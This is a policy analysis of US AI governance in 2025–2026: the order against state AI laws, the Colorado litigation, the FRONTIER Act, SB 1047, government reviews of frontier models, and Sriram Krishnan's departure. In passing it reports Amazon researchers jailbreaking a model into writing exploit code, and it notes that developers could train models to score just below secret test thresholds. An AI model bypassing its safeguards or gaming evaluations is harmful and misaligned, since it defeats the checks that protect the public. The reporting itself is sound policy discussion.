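In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in full in the Federal Register, Trump complained that 50 sets of rules were hard on start-ups, that some states were forcing companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some state laws affected business in other states. He then assigned six main tasks.

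| Who | Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 10 January 2026 | Attorney general's memo on 9 January |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March | Missed; not out by 24 April |
| Commerce Department | Make states on the list ineligible for some broadband money | 11 March | Missed; not out by 24 April |
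| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when consumer protection law overrides state AI laws | 11 March | Draft published on 1 July |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national reporting standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | Had to wait for the list |
| Sacks and Kratsios | Write a recommendation for Congress | None | Published on 20 March |

Trump also told every agency to consider whether it could refuse grants to states with conflicting AI laws, or make those states promise not to enforce the laws while they received the money. The AI Action Plan had only suggested taking a state's laws into account.

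The delays matter because several of the tasks depend on the Commerce list. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) called the tasks tough assignments on a tight timeline for agencies whose new policies had to hold up in court. While the tasks were overdue, White House staff phoned legislators in Republican states to get AI bills changed. Axios called this a "whack-a-mole" approach, but the calls may have affected state laws more than some of the formal tasks did.

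### Why an order is not enough

Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* pointed out that Trump did not claim to be canceling any state law. BEAD is the federal broadband program. According to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, a company cannot ignore a state law until the Justice Department sues and a judge blocks enforcement. The Commerce Department refers state laws to the task force, but the Justice Department can also sue without a referral.

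Trump suggested two main arguments for these lawsuits. One is that a state law interferes with trade between states, which is hard to win because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers must keep pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. The other is that federal regulations already override the state law. But there are few federal regulations on AI for a state law to conflict with, partly because Trump canceled Biden's order.

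The FTC's task was meant to fill this gap. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the argument is that a state requires such deception when it makes a company change a model's truthful answers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The argument is also hard to apply to models that make predictions, such as those that score loan applicants, because it is often unclear what the "truthful" score would be.

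Free speech is probably the administration's best argument, at least against laws that make companies publish information. In 2024 a federal appeals court used it to block part of a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderated posts.

### The signing

At the signing in the Oval Office, Trump handed Krishnan a pen and said that AI policy would not function well without him. The remark suggests that Trump knew Krishnan and considered him one of the people running AI policy, a level of recognition most White House staff don't have. But presidents are generous with praise at signings, so it is weak evidence of what Krishnan did.

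In the order, Trump told officials to consult Sacks, Kratsios, the president's economic adviser and the White House counsel. He gave Krishnan's post no formal role in this order or in the January order that led to the AI Action Plan. In the *Law, disrupted* interview, Krishnan said "we" when explaining the decision to issue the order but did not say which parts were his.

### What happened to Colorado's law

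Trump singled out only one state law in the order, a 2024 Colorado law meant to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". If a bank in Denver used a software company's AI to decide who got a loan, the law would have required both companies to take steps to keep the system from discriminating by race, sex and other traits. The bank would also have had to assess the system's effects. A rejected applicant could have asked for an explanation and a review by a human.

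Colorado's AI law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. This was the first time the department had intervened against a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department objected that the law made companies guard against discrimination but allowed them to discriminate to increase diversity. It also argued that the disclosure rules forced companies to speak.

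Three days later, a judge put enforcement on hold with the agreement of xAI and Colorado's attorney general. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional, though *Colorado AI law in flux*, a guide by the law firm McDermott, describes this as a court blocking the law. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bank must still tell applicants that it uses AI, explain a rejection within 30 days and offer human review. The new law does not require either company to prevent discrimination or assess the system's effects, but older laws against discrimination in lending still apply.

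The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado without a court ruling, but it wasn't solely responsible. Legislators had already postponed the law once, and the replacement follows recommendations from a group that Polis brought together before Trump signed the order. The lawsuit probably added pressure on people who were already looking for an alternative to the law.

A national law might have affected Colorado less than the order did. The leading proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would override state laws only on the catastrophic risks of the most powerful models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office defines these as risks of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Loan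 decisions don't carry risks of this kind, so even Colorado's 2024 law would have survived.

California's SB 53 makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Trump did not mention it in the order, but Trahan's office lists it among the FRONTIER Act's targets, along with similar laws in New York and Illinois. The bill forbids "new" obligations, which could be read as leaving existing laws in place, but its sponsors clearly did not intend that.

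### The recommendations and the "four Cs"

The White House sent Congress four pages of recommendations on 20 March 2026. Axios called them "more a list of priorities" than a plan. The White House wanted Congress to override state laws that burden AI development, without creating a new federal regulator. In return, Congress would give parents more control over how their children use AI, protect people from unauthorized digital copies of themselves, keep data centers from raising household electricity bills, and stop the government from pressuring AI companies to censor.

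Krishnan summed up the protections as "the four Cs": creators, communities, children and censorship. His example for creators was someone using AI to pretend to be Taylor Swift. He said communities should have rights when a company builds a data center nearby, and models should not tell children to do unhealthy things. He used "censorship" mostly to mean political bias in models.

He also told *Law, disrupted* that the December order protects people in these four ways until Congress acts, but the order doesn't provide those protections. Its one sentence on the four subjects describes what a future national framework should do. Trump also told Sacks and Kratsios not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, on most data center matters or on how states buy and use AI. That limit applies only to their recommendation, so the Justice Department could still sue over a child safety law if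 the attorney general thought it unlawful.

### The case for one rule

Krishnan told Quinn that no entrepreneur should have to hire "a bunch of lawyers" to work out how to launch a model in 50 states. He thought the large states were the real problem, because New York and California "can really lay down the law" for everyone else. A company can't ignore California, and following California's rules everywhere is usually cheaper than making a separate product for the state. People in other states, such as Ohio, then use products governed by rules from legislators they can't vote out.

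There is a good argument for one national rule on how companies build the most powerful models. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state effectively decides how that model is trained. The number of state AI laws is also growing quickly. When Trump signed the order, Sacks said states had already passed more than 100.

The argument for a single national rule is less convincing for small companies. Krishnan's examples of products that would be hard to launch were ChatGPT, Claude, Muse Spark and Grok, all made by very large or very well-funded companies. SB 53 puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so most start-ups are exempt from them. Laws on how businesses use AI, such as Colorado's, do apply to small companies. But banks and employers already deal with different state laws on lending and hiring, and it isn't obvious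 why they should need a single rule only when they use AI.

### The case against

State officials object that they would lose their laws and might get nothing in return. Law360's *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity by the Numbers* reports that 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in November 2025 to oppose a federal ban on state AI laws, emphasizing the risks to children. The next month, 42 attorneys general demanded that 13 technology companies test their chatbots for safety. Quinn agrees with Krishnan about the patchwork, but his complaint that Congress had failed for years to pass a national privacy law is the best evidence for the states' side. If Congress also fails to pass an AI law, only the states will be making rules.

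Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media opposed both the 2025 ban and the order. An exemption for child safety laws might not satisfy them, because many laws that protect children also protect adults. If a state requires chatbots to respond properly to users who talk about suicide, a company could argue that this is a general AI law, which the exemption does not cover. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem because it leaves regulation of chatbots' everyday behavior to the states.

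Some of the strongest opposition has come from Trump's own side. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called taking this power from the states a subsidy to big technology companies, and Senator Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, have also fought preemption. Conservatives have long argued that states should govern themselves, and many of these opponents think the technology companies censored them and see little reason to trust the same companies with fewer rules. Krishnan has no very good answer to the argument for state self-government, since he would keep California from setting rules for Ohio by having Washington set them for both states.

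AI safety advocates worry most about timing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, says the FRONTIER Act would override state laws immediately, while the outside auditors the bill relies on would take years to set up. The override also has no end date. The criticism is fair, and Congress could easily fix the problem by keeping state laws in force until the auditors are ready.

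As written, the federal rules would be tougher than California's SB 53. They include yearly audits, which SB 53 lacks, and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The commerce secretary could also stop a company from releasing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill's sponsors have already narrowed it once in response to critics. In June, Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft that would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". The sponsors then limited the override of state laws to catastrophic risk. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft, now supports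 the bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. So some opponents will accept a national rule if it replaces only state laws on the same subject.

### Was SB 1047 a ban on open source?

Krishnan's main example of state overreach was SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Krishnan told Quinn that the bill "essentially tried to ban open source across the country" and would have made open-source models illegal in practice by exposing the companies' chief executives to "personal criminal liability".

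The claim about criminal liability is wrong. An earlier version of the bill required developers to certify under penalty of perjury that they were following it, so an executive who lied could have faced charges. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, removed this provision in August 2024, before the legislature passed the bill. Under the final text, California's attorney general could sue a company for civil penalties, but releasing a model was not a crime.

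The bill didn't ban open-source models either. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the leading open-weight model at the time, had used less than half that many operations. Developers of covered models would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. The shutdown rule applied only to copies the developer controlled, so a company would not have had to shut down copies other people had downloaded.

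A stronger version of Krishnan's argument concerns open models. Once a company has released a model's weights, it cannot take them back, and other people can cheaply remove the safeguards. Under SB 1047, the original developer could still have been responsible for what those people did with the model, unless they had spent at least $10 million modifying it. A cautious company might have decided not to release its next large model. Many researchers who work on open models made this point in 2024, and it was a serious objection. But it is a prediction about how companies would have reacted to the risk of a lawsuit, and Krishnan presented it as what the law would have done.

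He was right that the bill would have mattered far outside California, because it applied to any developer that offered a covered model in the state. His firm at the time, a16z, was one of the bill's most active opponents.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The order has not stopped states from passing AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models, later the same month, and Illinois legislators passed their own frontier-model law in the spring. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warnings. Some legislators may have dropped or weakened bills because of the order, but that effect is hard to measure.

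Colorado is still the main test in court. McDermott expects xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the replacement law too. Under the April agreement, xAI has 28 days after the state finishes its detailed rules to ask the judge to block the law. Colorado will not enforce anything until two weeks after the judge decides. The free speech argument may be weaker this time because the new law requires less disclosure.

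Krishnan told Quinn in July that he was "very hopeful" about Congress but did not know whether a bill would pass. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by 17 September, 11 AI bills had got through committee and none had reached the House floor. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January expires, and its sponsors have to start again.

Democrats will then control both chambers, and they want a different kind of national rule. On 19 November Trahan proposed what she calls "floor preemption". States could keep any law that protects people more than the federal one, which would replace only weaker laws. If California's incident reporting rules were stricter than the federal ones, for example, companies would have to follow California's.

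That would be a national minimum, so California and New York could still go further and companies would still follow their rules everywhere, which was the problem Krishnan complained about most. Trump could veto such a bill, and Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities to override him, but a veto would leave the state laws as they are. Obernolte and Trahan's July version is the obvious compromise, because it gives companies one set of rules for catastrophic risk and leaves nearly everything else to the states. It would require Trump to accept laws like Colorado's and Democrats to give up SB 53.

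## Government checks on frontier models in 2026 and his promise of no licensing agency

The administration started checking frontier models while Congress was still arguing over a national law on them. On 3 July 2026, three days after his last day at the White House, Krishnan said that a central agency for approving AI models was "never, never going to happen under President Trump", PYMNTS reported. Earlier that week, the Commerce Department lifted an order that had kept Anthropic's newest public model off the market since mid-June. OpenAI was still waiting to release its new model to the public.

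### Before or after his announcement?

The government acted against both companies after Krishnan announced his departure but before he left office. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates for the company's own models.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic shares Mythos with a limited group of companies and institutions |
| 5 May | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
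| 21 May | Trump postpones signing an order on AI and cybersecurity |
| 2 June | Trump signs the order |
| 6 June | Krishnan announces that he is leaving |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from both models, and Anthropic shuts them off for everyone |
| 24 June | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tells staff that the government has asked for a limited release of GPT-5.6 |
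| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets selected organizations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI starts its limited release |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the remaining restrictions; Krishnan's last day |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

The request to OpenAI may be a little older than the first reports of it. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the company was already discussing the release with officials before Anthropic shut off its models.

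### Anthropic's warning and the May agreements

Anthropic told the government about Mythos on its own initiative. Krishnan told *Law, disrupted* that he wasn't sure which office the company had approached first, and said only that it happened in the week or two before Project Glasswing. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that Anthropic considered the model too good at finding security holes to distribute widely.

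The White House felt caught by surprise, but the government already had a way to learn about such models. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed testing agreements with the Commerce Department center now called CAISI, as MeriTalk noted. If CAISI had seen Mythos, the surprise may have been partly due to a failure to share information between offices.

The May agreements added three more companies. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says that companies often give CAISI versions of their models with fewer safeguards or none. Testers can then see what a model can do, not just how often it refuses. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests can be on classified systems. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

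The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* credits Krishnan with helping to broker these agreements. Bloomberg said only that he was on the team that helped get the companies to agree. The official announcement mentions Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and quotes CAISI's director, Chris Fall, but does not mention Krishnan. This omission is weak evidence against his involvement, because a department has little reason to credit White House staff in its own press release. He was probably one of several people who helped, while CAISI made the agreements.

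The Next Web also reported that the agreements gave the government 30 days to review each model. The official announcement doesn't mention a time limit. The figure probably comes from the order that Trump signed in June.

### How the June order works

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but put it off that day, saying he didn't support parts of it, according to Roll Call (2026). The lobbying firm BGR (2026) wrote that he rejected the draft hours before the planned signing, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, and that the final order was a scaled-back version. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, noted that the final order was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May. Either Trump's changes were small or the leaked draft already included them. If the report about Sacks is right, he still had a lot of influence two months after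 giving up his White House role.

Krishnan's part in the order is unclear. American Kahani's *Sriram Krishnan Departs the White House* (2026) calls it the capstone of his time in office but mentions no work he did on it. The order gives no task to the NEC, where he was working.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the review. A company developing a model that is unusually good at finding security holes, for example, can ask the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials, including Kratsios. The decision depends on classified tests of the model's hacking ability.

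If the model is covered, the company can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The company and the government also choose "trusted partners", who get the model before everyone else so that they can protect important systems.

The order counts the 30 days back from when the company releases the model to "other trusted partners", though press reports usually describe them as 30 days before a model's release. The public could therefore wait longer. Krishnan told Quinn that the people who protect the country's systems should see a model "maybe a few days" before those who wish it harm, a much shorter head start than the order allows.

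The review also covers less than Krishnan suggested. He said it was for models that reach "certain high cyber and, you know, other capabilities", but the order's tests measure only hacking ability. The review would not cover a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was poor at hacking, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

The division of work between the agencies is confusing. The Commerce Department had already made CAISI the industry's main contact for testing. In the June order, Trump put the NSA in charge of deciding which models are covered and listed the Commerce Department only among the agencies to consult, but CAISI still tested GPT-5.6.

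A company that declines the review faces no penalty under the order, as The Next Web pointed out. The order says that "nothing in this section" authorizes a mandatory license for new AI models. A White House official later cited this as a bar on mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But the sentence applies only to that section of the order. Officials keep their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

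### The order against Anthropic

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, passes requests about hacking and some about biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations for finding and fixing security holes.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred every foreigner from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

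Researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several security holes and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells its models, so it had little reason to make up a problem.

Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. It tested older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found they could identify the same holes. Every model it tested could also write the code. If this is right, the ban did little for security, since a foreign hacker could have used Kimi instead. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government hasn't published evidence against it.

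The government's best defense is that it could not know on the first day how serious the problem was. Officials had learned of a hole in the safeguards on one of the world's best hacking models, which was available to hundreds of millions of people. Stopping access before investigating was defensible. It is harder to defend sending a letter that, according to Anthropic, gave no details of the problem the company was supposed to fix.

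The letter is not public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concluded that the Commerce Department was probably using a 2018 law on exports. That law lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a license for a particular export. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chip equipment to Chinese companies, but it had never before applied one to every foreigner in the world. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, so the letter could apply to foreign users in California.

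The two sides settled the matter in 18 days. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside federal testers, and computing power for their research. Some of these promises continued work that Anthropic was already doing. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the department dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

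### The request to OpenAI

The government treated OpenAI more gently. The Office of the National Cyber Director and OSTP, Krishnan's former office, asked the company to give GPT-5.6 to a small group before releasing it widely. Axios reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Its source explained that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and denied that the administration was suddenly becoming stricter.

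About 20 organizations got the first version, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Accounts differ on how much say the government had in choosing them. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, wrote that the government had to clear each customer. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were participating, which is much less restrictive than needing approval for them.

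CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The public got the model 13 days after the limited release began. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process "should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

Some people suspected that the administration had singled out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests instead that officials were worried about a type of model and not just one company. But Anthropic got an order rather than a request, so the earlier dispute could still have affected how officials treated it.

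### Did the administration abandon its light touch?

Quinn asked Krishnan whether the administration had flip-flopped. Krishnan disputed this and said the government can oppose red tape and still want to protect critical systems from a dangerous model. He recalled that Vance would say he trusted Microsoft and Apple to look after themselves, then ask who would protect a water treatment plant in Indiana. Krishnan also stressed that the checks apply to very few models, and said "the government doesn't care" if a model is amazing at something unrelated to security.

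This is a good case for giving defenders a head start. A small water company can't find and repair every hole in its software on the day a new hacking model comes out, but a few weeks' warning might let its suppliers fix the worst ones. Almost everyone in this dispute, including Anthropic and OpenAI, accepts some version of the idea.

Krishnan's case against an agency is weaker. He uses "FDA for AI" to mean a body that takes months to approve a model. He also drew a comparison with nuclear power, saying that the government had not approved any reactor for more than 30 years before Trump returned. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed two reactors in Georgia in 2012, and both are now running. His broader point, that a cautious agency can nearly stop an industry, is fair.

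The comparison with the FDA also leaves out the procedural protections that drug companies have. Anthropic got only a letter on a Friday evening, whereas the FDA publishes what evidence it wants, works to deadlines and gives reasons when it rejects a drug. Companies can also challenge its decisions in court.

Several critics argue that the administration has created a licensing system without the rules that usually come with one. Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein titled their Lawfare analysis of the order "AI Governance by Phone Call". Just Security warned that private, one-off orders leave the public and the industry guessing about what the threat is. Anthropic said that if the government applied the same standard to every company, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because no company can make a model that is impossible to jailbreak.

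Officials added to the confusion about whether the government was approving models. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A week later, when Axios reported that OpenAI had approval for GPT-5.6, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted."

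Supporters of mandatory testing think the main problem is that the system depends on trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the country should not accept important AI systems on "institutional faith" without evidence that others can check. Anthropic warned the government about Mythos, though no rule required it to. A less careful company could release a similar model without warning officials first. If people could download the model's weights, a later order to withdraw it would be nearly useless.

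Krishnan could answer that mandatory tests would slow American companies while Chinese ones kept releasing models, and that the large American labs already cooperate. The second point has some merit, since five of them have testing agreements. But a law would matter most for a company that doesn't cooperate, and an agreement that companies are free to leave can't make such a company accept testing.

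The two groups of critics want compatible things, and Anthropic belongs to both. It thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a public process set by law. The FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary that power for imminent catastrophic risks.

### Where a review becomes a license

Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's permission before it can act. Three cases help show how close the 2026 checks came to licensing.

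The review is voluntary on paper, since the order lets a company decline to submit its model, but a company that sells to the government may worry about its contracts. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described technology companies pitching ideas to keep federal contracts flowing. According to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Amodei refused a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If officials made that request before 12 June, Anthropic said no and then got an order, which would make later requests look much less voluntary.

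OpenAI had no legal duty to accept the request to delay GPT-5.6, and it could have released the model to everyone on 26 June. But its main competitor's best models were still off the market when Altman told staff about the limited release. Quartz (2026) argued that a list of customers chosen by the government went beyond the voluntary review in Trump's order. That is right if the government could reject customers. Records of the talks would help settle whether OpenAI had a real choice, especially if they show whether anyone mentioned export controls.

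Anthropic, which had to withdraw a model, clearly faced a license requirement. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Lutnick wrote in a letter of 30 June that a license was "no longer required" to export the models. Anthropic had therefore needed one for 18 days to let foreigners use its best models. This was an export license, not a general license to release AI, but it had the same effect because the company couldn't tell which users were foreign.

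Krishnan was right that Trump had not created a new agency, and most AI models still faced no federal check before release. But he was wrong when, on 28 July, he called the possibility of the government blocking a model "theoretical and moot". The government had blocked one less than seven weeks earlier. For at least part of that summer, the administration had abandoned its light-touch approach to models that are very good at hacking.

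### What had changed by December 2026

The administration replaced some of this improvisation with a standard process, but it did not publish the rules. Trump's order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that they had met the deadline after getting comments from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Companies went to Washington on 4 August to go through what Forlini (2026) called the current draft, so it may still have changed.

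The framework was supposed to set out how the government would keep a company's model secret and secure during the 30 days, and which trusted partners would get it next. It was unclear whether these would include foreign governments. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would see the details. A White House official acknowledged that the framework was not classified, but said this didn't mean the administration was "going to broadcast them to everyone".

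Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense because a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. The European Union publishes its criteria for classifying AI systems, as Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) pointed out, but those criteria aren't a test of hacking ability. The argument for secrecy doesn't apply to the rest of the framework, such as how long a review takes or what a company can do if it disagrees with the result.

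Secrecy also helps large companies. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that groups on the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Nvidia, which makes open models, did attend the August meetings. But a start-up that hasn't seen the rules can't plan a release around them as its larger competitors can. That fits badly with Krishnan's promise that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

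The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile proposed making one part of the process less arbitrary with a common score for jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score is based on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. Anthropic says Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. A short prompt that anyone could find online and use to attack many kinds of systems would score high on all four.

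A score like this would help officials explain why they restrict one model and not another, but they would not have to follow it. Congress had not made testing mandatory by December, so companies could still decline a review. The Commerce Department also kept the export powers it had used against Anthropic.

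## Why he left and how people reacted

In his post of 6 June 2026, Krishnan called his time in the White House "the privilege of a lifetime" and thanked Trump and Sacks, but he did not explain why he was leaving. PYMNTS' account of his Financial Times interview four weeks later covers what Trump would never do on AI and does not discuss Krishnan's decision to leave.

At the end of July, John Quinn asked Krishnan on *Law, disrupted* what he would do next. Krishnan said he was being "mysterious and vague", but that he wanted to "continue that work" and help with problems such as getting data centers built and bringing production back to the United States. He also thought the next 18 months to two years would be critical, which was an obvious reason to stay in the White House. Either he thought he could do more elsewhere, or he had reasons he didn't mention.

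Krishnan sounded on good terms with his former colleagues. He said he talked to his friends in the administration "all the time", and he kept saying "we" when he meant the government. A bitter exit therefore seems unlikely, though he would also have reason to stay friendly if he hoped to influence his former colleagues.

### Plans for a firm of his own

Krishnan had considered starting his own investment fund before he decided to join the government, according to *特朗普前AI顾问斯里拉姆・克里希南拟募集5亿美元AI风投基金* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The article summarizes The Information's October report on his new fund and cites three people familiar with the matter.

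This fits his November 2024 announcement that he would leave a16z, which Axios reported came before Trump's job offer. A partner who leaves a large venture firm without announcing a new job may well be planning one. If so, working for Trump delayed his plan by about a year and a half, and he returned to it in June 2026.

This is probably the best explanation of why he would leave at some point, but it doesn't explain why he left in June 2026. The people who described his earlier plans may also have wanted to help him, because an investor raising money looks better if he is following a long-held ambition than if he has just lost an argument in Washington. Zakrzewski's source for the June report also said that Krishnan was leaving to start an institution to influence policy, which does not sound much like a venture fund.

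### The midterms and other departures

The Information also mentioned the November midterms. According to 金融界, many people from Silicon Valley went back to venture firms and technology companies before the vote, which is a common time for officials to leave. The president's party usually loses seats in the midterms. If it loses Congress, White House staff can expect more investigations and more difficulty getting laws passed.

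Several people who worked on AI policy left during Trump's first two years back in office.

| Official | Government job | Left | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball | OSTP adviser who drafted the AI Action Plan | August 2025 | A think tank |
| David Sacks | AI and crypto czar | March 2026 | Advisory council; his venture firm |
| Sriram Krishnan | Senior policy adviser on AI | 30 June 2026 | His own fund |
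| Thomas Lind | AI policy adviser, Office of the National Cyber Director | After mid-June 2026 | OpenAI's national security team |
| Sihao Huang | Senior official at OSTP | By early October 2026 | Head of frontier compute strategy at Anthropic |

The midterms explain only some of these departures. Ball left 15 months before the vote, and Sacks had a legal reason to leave when he did. Lind's plans to leave became public in mid-June, during a fight between his boss, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in the response to new AI models, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. Axios didn't connect Lind's departure to the fight.

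Lind and Huang went to companies whose models the government was testing. AI companies were eager to hire people who understood Washington, so officials had a good reason to leave whether or not an election was coming. Krishnan had even more options because he had already been a partner at a large venture firm.

### What Sacks gave up and kept

Sacks's departure mattered most for Krishnan. Krishnan has said that Sacks recruited him to the administration, according to the Revolving Door Project's critical profile, *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

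Sacks left because he had reached the 130-day limit for special government employees. He told Bloomberg that he had "used up" his days, according to DL News' *President Trump's crypto czar is stepping down*. They lasted until 26 March 2026 because he had not served them consecutively, as Mitchell (2026) explained in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. Reuters noted that earlier that month he had said the United States should "declare victory and get out" of the Iran war, a rare call from a prominent official. But Reuters did not link this to his departure, and the 130-day limit is enough to explain it.

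Sacks gave up the title of czar and his part in running AI policy from inside the White House. He became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee of outside experts and business leaders that includes Mark Zuckerberg. The council makes recommendations but has no power over agencies. The new role let Sacks advise on what he called "an expanded range of technology topics". He also kept his access to Trump and had the support of Innovation Council Action, a new group with $100 million, according to a news summary by the website Allmind. His venture firm, Craft Ventures, has since been trying to raise a $1 billion fund.

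In June, PYMNTS's *Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishan Departs* and The Next Web still called Sacks the White House czar, although he had left that role. devtake, a technology blog, expected Krishnan's work to go back to Sacks, who no longer had a White House job that could absorb it.

Krishnan lost his closest ally in the White House when Sacks left, which may have made his own job less attractive. But he stayed and took a new position at the NEC within days. There is no report that he faced a limit on how many days he could work.

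### Was he losing the argument over frontier models?

His move to the NEC is the best evidence that something changed his mind, because people rarely take a new position they expect to leave within three months. Between the end of March, when he moved, and 6 June, when he announced his departure, Anthropic revealed Mythos, senior officials became much more interested in AI, and Trump signed an order asking companies for early access to their models. Krishnan had argued for leaving the companies alone, and he could have decided that this was no longer the job he wanted.

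There is also a more mundane explanation for the move. Krishnan had in practice worked for Sacks, and after Sacks left, the White House needed to find a place for him. He might have agreed to stay for a few months to help with the proposal for a national AI law, which the White House had just sent to Congress.

金融界 goes much further and reports as fact that he left because Mythos had challenged the administration's loose approach to regulation. This claim doesn't deserve much weight, because the article gives no source for it, though it attributes most of its other revelations to people familiar with the fund.

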